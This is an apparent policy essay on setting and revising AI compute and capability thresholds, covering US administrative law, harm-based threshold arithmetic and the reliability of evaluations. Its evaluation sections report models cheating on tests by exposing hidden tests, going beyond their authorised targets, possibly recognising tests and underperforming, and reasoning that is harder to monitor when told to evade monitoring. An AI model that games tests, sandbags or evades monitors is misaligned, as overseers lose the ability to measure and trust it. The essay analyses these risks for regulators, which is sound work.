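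In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed federal regulators' 1981 decision to cancel a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Most carmakers had planned to install belts that people could easily detach, so the regulators doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Court held that this did not justify cancelling the whole requirement, because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags. A court could raise the same objection if an agency abolished a compute threshold because efficient models fell below it, without considering whether to keep the threshold and add a capability test.

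In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed the FCC's decision to start treating isolated swear words on television as indecent, which it had previously tolerated. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if its new factual findings contradict earlier ones, or if people have made serious commitments in reliance on the old policy.

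If the agency suddenly lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations, a developer halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^25 could claim that it had relied on the old threshold. The claim would be weaker if the statute required yearly updates, because the developer would have known that the threshold was temporary. The agency could address much of what remained of the claim by giving existing projects time to comply.

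Agencies must also respond to serious objections from commenters. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce smog-forming pollution from 23 states. It thought EPA had probably failed to explain whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some of the states dropped out. An AI agency could make the same mistake if commenters questioned its estimate of algorithmic progress and it did not consider the consequences of that estimate being wrong.

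### Kagan's warning about AI

Kagan, dissenting in Loper Bright, warned that courts would now play a commanding role in every area of regulation, including rules on AI development. In her view, many disputes about the meaning of a statute are really about science or policy. Congress once ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon, and somebody had to decide how many sightseeing flights that allowed. Kagan thought an agency was better suited to decide that than a judge. Roberts answered that courts regularly handle technical statutes with help from the parties, and that the agency's expertise can still persuade them.

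*Legal Considerations* suggests that Kagan somewhat overstated the danger for rhetorical effect, since Congress can still tell an agency to define a particular term. This argument is convincing for the threshold itself, but less so for the terms that determine what counts toward it. Suppose Congress lets an agency set and update the number of operations used to "train" a model, and a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Whether the large model's compute counts depends on the meaning of "train". An agency with power only over the number would have to persuade a court to accept its reading of that word.

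The issue could affect many models because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Congress could also let the agency define how to count compute, but legislators cannot foresee every term that a new technique will make ambiguous.

Kagan also cited research finding that judges agreed more often, and divided less along partisan lines, when they applied Chevron. Without Chevron, whether a doubtful definition survives may depend more on which judges hear the case. *Legal Considerations* concedes that agencies may also regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits. Kagan's warning is strongest for questions that Congress did not anticipate and weakest for a threshold that Congress has expressly told an agency to revise.

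### The record for a lower compute threshold

Suppose a statute tells an agency to update a compute threshold so that it covers models posing a significant risk, and the agency wants to lower the figure from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25. Before it acts, it should put the following on the record:

- the statutory words that authorise the change, and how the new figure serves the purpose that Congress set
- test results for models in the range it wants to add, including results that found no danger
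- its estimate of algorithmic progress, with the range of uncertainty and the reason for its choice
- the number of models and developers it would newly cover, and their costs if the statute makes cost relevant
- the alternatives it considered, such as a smaller cut or an additional capability test
- answers to the main objections from commenters
- an acknowledgement that it is changing position, and a plan for training runs already under way

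In an emergency, the agency may have to act before it has a full record. Congress can postpone direct review of a temporary order, as the Supreme Court allowed for drug scheduling in Touby v. United States, but the agency would still need the full record to defend a permanent rule.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, so an agency that cited only the one most favourable to its proposal could be challenged for ignoring contrary evidence. The agency would be safer if it published the whole range, explained why a cut to 3 × 10^25 was reasonable despite the uncertainty, and relied mainly on tests of models between the old and new thresholds. A court would then be reviewing a scientific prediction whose weaknesses the agency had disclosed, as in Baltimore Gas, and would probably defer to it.

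## Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on harm

An agency that sets a capability threshold has to explain why it chose one test score and not another. The legislature is concerned with deaths and damage, which no test of a model measures directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, connect test scores to harm with a two-layer design. The legislature or regulator sets a limit on expected harm, called the risk threshold. Analysts then work out which capabilities would push expected harm past that limit, and developers test their models for those capabilities.

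### Which layer changes with what

To derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm, analysts map the routes by which a model could contribute to harm, such as giving laboratory advice that helps someone carry out an attack with a pathogen. They estimate how likely each step in a route is, then look for the capability level at which expected harm would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

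Most other industries compare an estimate of risk directly with the limit, without using a capability threshold. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Risk estimates for AI are not good enough for companies to base decisions mainly on them. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Test results are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to use the risk limit to help set them. American nuclear regulators similarly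 use safety goals to decide what to require of power plants.

The limit is still useful because it puts different dangers on one scale. Without it, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A company might also set its threshold too low if it asks only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely that is.

The limit on harm should change through politics, because it depends on how much people value lives, the benefits of AI and caution. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set it, since people outside the companies bear the harm. The capability threshold should change with evidence about attackers, defences and damage, which an agency can judge. The Clean Air Act divides decisions similarly. Congress sets the degree of protection, and EPA sets the pollutant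 concentrations.

The division is imperfect because, when the evidence is uncertain, the agency must decide whether to use a central estimate or a cautious one, and that is partly a value judgment. A legislature that cares which estimate the agency uses should specify it in the statute.

### The arithmetic

The basic formula is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $40 million a year. The legislature allows a model to add at most $50 million. If the model affects only the chance of success, the threshold is

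p* = p₀ + L / (N × h),

where p₀ is the baseline success rate, L the limit on added harm, N the number of attempts and h the harm per success. This gives 2% plus 2.5%, or 4.5%. If new evidence shows that each success costs $4 million, the threshold falls to 3.25% although the limit has not moved.

| Change from the starting case | Attempts | Harm per success | Limit on added harm | Threshold success rate |
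|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $2 million | $50 million | 4.5% |
| Harm per success doubles | 1,000 | $4 million | $50 million | 3.25% |
| Legislature halves the limit | 1,000 | $2 million | $25 million | 3.25% |
| Model also attracts new attackers | 1,500 | $2 million | $50 million | 3% |

Doubling the estimated harm per success and halving the limit produce the same threshold, but an agency may make only the first change on its own authority. The agency should therefore publish its inputs with the result, so that nobody can present a political change as a scientific one. The number of attempts matters because, as the last row shows, a model that raised it to 2,250 would use up the whole limit without making any single attack more likely to succeed.

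The statute also has to define the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that it could be the risk with or without existing AI systems. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, five successive models could each add $40 million and stay under the limit, while together adding $200 million. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would prevent this. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months would exclude harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

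### How three companies word their thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to turn companies' existing thresholds into a common minimum that outsiders could check. They compare the wording that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by April 2026, which this table paraphrases:

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
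| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Upper level: significantly helps stronger groups, such as expert-backed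 teams, towards weapons far worse than COVID-19 |
| Automated AI research | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Doubles the rate of progress, plausibly through automation |

OpenAI words its cyber thresholds as capabilities, while Google DeepMind words its threshold as added harm. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if few criminals could get access to it. OpenAI's two levels also differ in how they relate to harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open unprecedented routes.

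Two models from April 2026 show the practical effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had removed that category from its policy in February.

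The biological thresholds agree more closely at the lower level, but only in wording. Anthropic acknowledged that its upper biological threshold, read literally, would cover many existing models, and said it would probably revise the text.

### The cyber model

Anterola and colleagues apply the expected-harm formula to ten kinds of cyberattack, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. They start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For each kind of attack, they choose a number of attempts, a success rate and a loss per success so that the ten products add up to $500 billion.

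They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. They assume 60% of these 5,000 extra attempts would succeed, based on the simulated attack. At $4 million per success, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion.

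The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 2 if the developer publishes the weights and close to 0 if only its own staff can use the model. The table gives the added harm per year for three estimates of the cost of cybercrime:

| Access to the model | $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
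| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Developer's staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion of harm a year. Harm from unrestricted access exceeds that amount throughout the range. Harm when access is limited to vetted users stays below it, but only because Anterola and colleagues assume, without supporting measurements, that vetting cuts exposure to between 0.1% and 9% of the public level, depending on the attacker's skill. They calculate that bringing the harm down to $1 billion would require safeguards that cut overall exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, which they offer as a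 target for auditors to check.

They also test how the total changes if defenders use AI, which their main estimate leaves out. They think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and other common attacks, which account for 73% of the total. If it cancelled half of the added harm from these attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain.

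The model has a more basic weakness as a way of deriving a threshold. The simulated attack affects only two of the ten kinds, so with c as the share of attempts in which the model completes it, the added harm in billions of dollars is

49.9 + 30c.

Even a model that never completed the attack would add $49.9 billion, so no score could keep a publicly available model under the $1 billion limit. If the limit applied only to the two kinds of attack for which the test provides evidence, it would correspond to c = 1/30, or a completion rate of about 3.3%. This threshold would depend entirely on the assumed volumes and losses.

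Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed threshold differently. It would require a developer to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack, which no model before 2026 had done. They acknowledge that this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. It may be a sensible warning point, but it does not follow from a limit on harm.

The 60% success rate is also doubtful. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% for the same quantity when they multiply success rates for the separate stages of an attack, taken mostly from another study of ransomware. They do not resolve the discrepancy. The lower figure would reduce the added harm from the two kinds of attack from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

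### Why there is no biological threshold

The same method did not produce a threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evading detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. A model that raised the chance at the planning stage from 50% to 100% would therefore only double the overall chance, which would stay low if the practical stages remained difficult.

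The product can also make an attack look harder than it is, because some stages offer several routes. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Automated laboratories and AI design tools may also make the practical stages easier over time.

The available tests mostly measure knowledge. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22% for experts, but this is weak evidence about whether a novice could carry out the later stages. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than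 its predecessor. The samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and nobody else can repeat the trials.

Analysts also have almost no history of sophisticated biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline. They can check assumptions about cybercrime against breach reports and insurance claims, but for biological attacks they must ask experts to judge how often a hypothetical attacker would succeed.

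Anterola and colleagues write that a threshold would require experts to estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with ranges of uncertainty, and a simulation to combine the estimates. The threshold might apply if the model doubled the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, provided the help came at the difficult practical stages. Nobody has yet collected suitable estimates for those stages.

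### Five times the usual rate of progress

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues base its threshold on the rate of progress instead of the expected-harm formula. The threshold is progress at least five times faster than a baseline rate over at least three months.

These numbers are meant to reconcile two companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold is double the usual rate of progress, which produces one extra year of progress over a year. At five times the usual rate, each month produces four extra months of progress, so gaining the same extra year takes three months. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either rate.

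To measure progress, they use the capability scale that Ho and colleagues developed from many benchmarks. If a company's newest leading model scores C₂ and an earlier one scored C₁, and the company released them at times t₁ and t₂, the threshold is crossed when

(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5r₀,

where r₀ is the baseline rate and the releases are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. Otherwise, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and the threshold might never apply.

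Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the scale, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress did not cross the threshold. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29.

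The common threshold can miss large gains in progress. A company that progressed at four times the baseline rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what either company's wording requires, without crossing the threshold. A ratio of 2.66 already exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's wording, though Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explain the gain. A test based on total extra progress within a year would avoid this problem.

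The test also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. And it cannot show whether rapid progress comes from automation or from more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually rapid progress deserves attention whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other dangers.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

A legislature could base its limit on harm figures already in the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold needs both the severity of an incident and its likelihood, and these figures cover only severity.

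Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year at something that would kill more than 50 people. If the legislature tolerates a 1 in 100 yearly chance that one succeeds, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If it tolerates only a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance, the limit falls to about 1 in 200,000. The permitted success rates differ by a factor of 100, even though the statutory harm is the same.

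Other industries have not agreed on an acceptable probability of disaster for AI regulators to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Dutch nuclear regulators use a sliding scale, under which an accident that kills 10 × N people may have a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵/N². The limit is therefore 1 in 2.5 million for 50 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Legislators could use a similar scale for AI to set stricter limits on larger disasters, but they would have to choose their own numbers because a model's users and victims may be anywhere in the world.

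The unit of harm also matters, because the $1 billion in SB 53 applies to a single incident, while the cyber model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. An AI model could add $67.9 billion in yearly harm without causing any incident that meets the statutory definition. The reverse problem arises for biological weapons, where Anthropic's upper threshold describes disasters far worse than COVID-19. A capability threshold based on it could miss attacks that kill 60 people.

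### What a testable clause must contain

Even a well-chosen capability level has no legal use until a tester can tell whether a model has reached it. A clause needs to state:

- the task, such as completing a named 32-step network attack from start to finish
- the test conditions, including the number of attempts, the software around the model and the amount of text it may process
- the elicitation, meaning the effort testers make, with tools, prompts and training, to bring out the model's full capability
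- whether the developer's safeguards are on or off
- the pass mark, such as a success rate
- the decision rule, including what happens when the result is uncertain

Company thresholds leave much of this unspecified. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but a tester would need to know how many systems and how well protected they must be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

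Anterola and colleagues define their cyber threshold more specifically, fixing the simulated attack and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The budget matters because a model that fails the test on a small budget could pass it on a larger one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

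They do not specify whether safeguards should be on during testing. Testing with safeguards off shows what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards. If testers leave safeguards on and the agency then applies an exposure factor that also accounts for safeguards, it will count the same protection twice.

OpenAI classified Astra in two steps, using a different standard of evidence in each. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned only that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. In September, *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold. Legislators have to choose which standard triggers a developer's duties. A developer with poor tests would have duties under the first standard, because it could not rule out the capability, but might avoid them under the second, because its tests might not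 detect the capability.

The rule must also do what its drafters intend. Anterola and colleagues did not want one lucky result to decide the outcome, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so a single success still meets the requirement. A drafter who wanted more evidence would have to set a higher minimum for the lower end.

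### Guesses that can be corrected

The method can be criticized for relying on guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe almost all the numbers in their cyber model as their own assumptions, and the formula can make them look more precise than they are. Developers also have a reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or that separate experts assess each stage of an attack so that no single expert controls the result.

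The main reply to the objection that such a calculation relies on guesses is that a threshold chosen without one does too. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help for novices has made assumptions about how many novices would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, but nobody can see or correct those assumptions. If the inputs were explicit, an insurer with better data on ransomware losses could show which number is wrong, and the agency could recalculate the threshold.

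When the inputs are explicit, an auditor can also see which errors matter. In the cyber model, the most sophisticated attackers account for only about $0.25 billion of the added harm, so even a tenfold error there would change little. The auditor should first measure the effect of vetting users, because the value assumed for it determines whether a restricted release stays below $1 billion.

The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because there have been almost no attacks to check the guesses against. Experts can narrow their disagreements and laboratory trials can test individual stages, but the overall estimate may remain unverifiable. Koessler and colleagues accept this limitation. They would use risk estimates to inform a capability threshold, alongside expert judgment and safe design, but would not let the estimates determine it until they become more reliable.

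## When a test result justifies changing a threshold

An agency needs test results to apply a capability threshold and, later, to revise it. Results can also show that a compute threshold is misplaced. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations shows a dangerous capability in testing, a threshold of 10^26 is too high. If many models trained with more than 10^26 operations don't show that capability, the threshold may be too low. Both conclusions assume that the test measured what the models can do, but several prominent tests in 2026 gave results that depended heavily on the testers' choices.

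### A time horizon of 11, 71 or over 270 hours

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

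GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

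METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

It isn't obvious whether a legal test should count a cheating attempt as a failure or a success. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show, although a regulator worried about cyberattacks might care about its ability to find exploits. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful laboratories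 could get different results.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable expert judgment, but an agency that cited it would be relying partly on the regulated company's own data.

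OpenAI also had to approve METR's report under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could solve this problem by giving outside testers the right to report everything to the agency, even if they publish less.

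### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses (software that connects the model to the test). In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

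| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a statute set a pass mark of 80%, Astra would pass at every setting with the Provider Adapter and at none with the standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

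ARC Prize explains that the harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies on equal terms, so it would suit a definition like the AI Act's, which depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Tests for a dangerous-capability threshold should use a set-up at least that strong, because a criminal would use the best software available.

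Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the standard harness. The gap is 92 percentage points in OpenAI's table but 55 when both models use the standard harness. An agency that projected a future threshold from the larger gap would be treating a change of software as an improvement in the model.

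### A mathematics test with faulty problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test.

Both the models and the test changed during those months. Network and other technical errors affected 8 of Grok 4's 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked these as wrong. If the model had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. In November 2025, Epoch also raised the limit on how much text models could use tenfold, because they were increasingly reaching it.

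The larger problem was errors in the questions and answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people checked the results, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June that errors affected 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

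Errors like these can make a legal threshold impossible to reach. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had caused Epoch to reject correct answers, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62%, and no model could have crossed a threshold of 70%. The agency would have taken the low scores as evidence that models were still too weak.

Once most models score close to 100% on a test, it can still show that a new model has passed an existing threshold, but not how far the model exceeds that threshold. An agency that wanted to raise the threshold would need a harder test.

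Harder tests are difficult to build. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that test designers must now give up at least one of four things: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading and the assumption that human experts do better. Epoch's newest mathematics test has 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Software can check the proofs, which removes most disputes over grading, but there is no human success rate to compare with a model's.

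OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the private part of the old Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that this access had helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Even so, a legal test should use problems that the companies it covers have not seen. It should also have more problems than Tier 4, where 41 private problems remain and each one changes the score by 2.4 percentage points.

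### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested might perform below its ability or behave better than it normally would. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not report that the model had deliberately lowered its scores. If a model did so, an agency could mistake its low score for evidence of safety.

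Testers can look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but this may become harder. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring. Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. In June, it warned that it could worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI reported such a drop in September. In a test with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement.

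METR thinks testing a model before release cannot settle this question, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They judge the top two not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests of biological knowledge do not show whether a model helps people do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless versions of tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models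 and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got at least as far as the other group in nearly every stage of the work.

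Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a moderate reduction in success, no effect, or more than a doubling.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core sequence, but under 7% did. At that rate, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12% with AI. For an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed roughly 310 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

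The trial also cannot supply a precise threshold. If a statute imposed duties once a model doubled a novice's chance of success, the central estimate of 1.42 would be below that threshold, but the interval includes 2. The estimate also describes ordinary users after four hours of training with AI, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. A determined attacker might get more help, but would have to set up a laboratory, whereas the participants had a fully equipped one.

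The results also came too late to describe the leading models. The researchers began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial. They published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. By then, Epoch had tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath. An agency could still use the results as a baseline for later trials.

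### Three decision rules

A statute can specify how an agency should act on an uncertain result. Suppose a law imposes duties on any model with a time horizon over 16 hours. The agency could act on the central estimate, act on the upper end of the confidence interval, or wait until a second laboratory replicates the result.

METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, so the first rule does not cover the model. The second rule does, because the interval extends to 40 hours. Under the third, the agency does nothing yet, and the model keeps whatever status the statute gives it in the meantime. The table also includes a stricter rule, which requires the lower end of the interval to exceed the limit.

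| Treatment of cheating | Horizon and interval in hours | Central estimate | Upper end | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 (5 to 40) | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Discarded | 71 (13 to 11,400) | covered | covered | not covered |
| Successes | over 270 (no interval given) | covered | covered | unknown |

A legislature that chooses a decision rule also needs to specify how to score cheating. If it left that to the testers, their choice would determine whether the law applied under the central-estimate rule.

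The agency could also weigh the two possible mistakes. If p is the chance that the model is really over the limit, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of covering it needlessly, the agency should cover the model when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If the error behind METR's standard interval is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, p is about 30%. The agency should then cover the model if missing it would be more than 2.3 times as harmful as covering it needlessly. This condition is easy to meet when coverage means a duty to run more tests, which costs little, but harder to meet when it means a ban on release.

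Replication would narrow the interval only slowly. If a second, independent test also gave 11.3 hours with the same interval, the combined interval would run from about 6 to 28 hours, and its upper end would still exceed the 16-hour limit. It would take about 14 such tests to bring the upper end below the limit. Laboratories that used the same tasks and scored cheating in the same way would also share the same errors, so a replication rule should require different tasks.

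### Different standards for tightening and loosening

A legislature may want to let an agency tighten a threshold on weaker evidence than it needs to loosen one. If the agency tightens by mistake, developers bear unnecessary costs until it corrects the error. Correcting a mistaken loosening may come too late if a developer has already published a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

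The logic of testing also supports requiring more evidence to raise a threshold than to lower it. One genuine success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a weak harness, set faulty problems or did not try hard enough. Similarly, one dangerous model below a compute threshold shows that the threshold misses something, but an agency would need to find many harmless models above the threshold to justify raising it. If the agency tested 30 randomly chosen models from the range it wanted to exempt and found none dangerous, up to about 10% of the models in that range could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

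A statute could let the agency tighten a threshold when the upper end of a sound test's uncertainty interval exceeds the limit. It could let the agency loosen the threshold only if the upper end fell below the limit in two independent tests that used different tasks and strong elicitation. The legislature would have to write this difference into the law, because American courts otherwise apply the same standard of review whether an agency tightens or loosens a rule.

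The main objection to an upper-end rule is that it covers more models when the tests are worse. A model with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours would exceed almost any limit, so its developer would face duties because the testers could not measure the model precisely. The opposite rule is also flawed, because a developer could avoid duties by making its model hard to test. An upper-end rule at least gives the developer a reason to cooperate, since better access for testers could narrow the interval. Legislators could also use the upper-end rule only for light duties, such as further testing, and require stronger evidence before an agency restricts a release.

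### Separate margins for entry and exit

A model close to a threshold may move back and forth across it, because developers update models after release and testers revise their tests. In January 2026, for example, Epoch corrected its handling of two Tier 4 problems and adjusted several models' existing scores.

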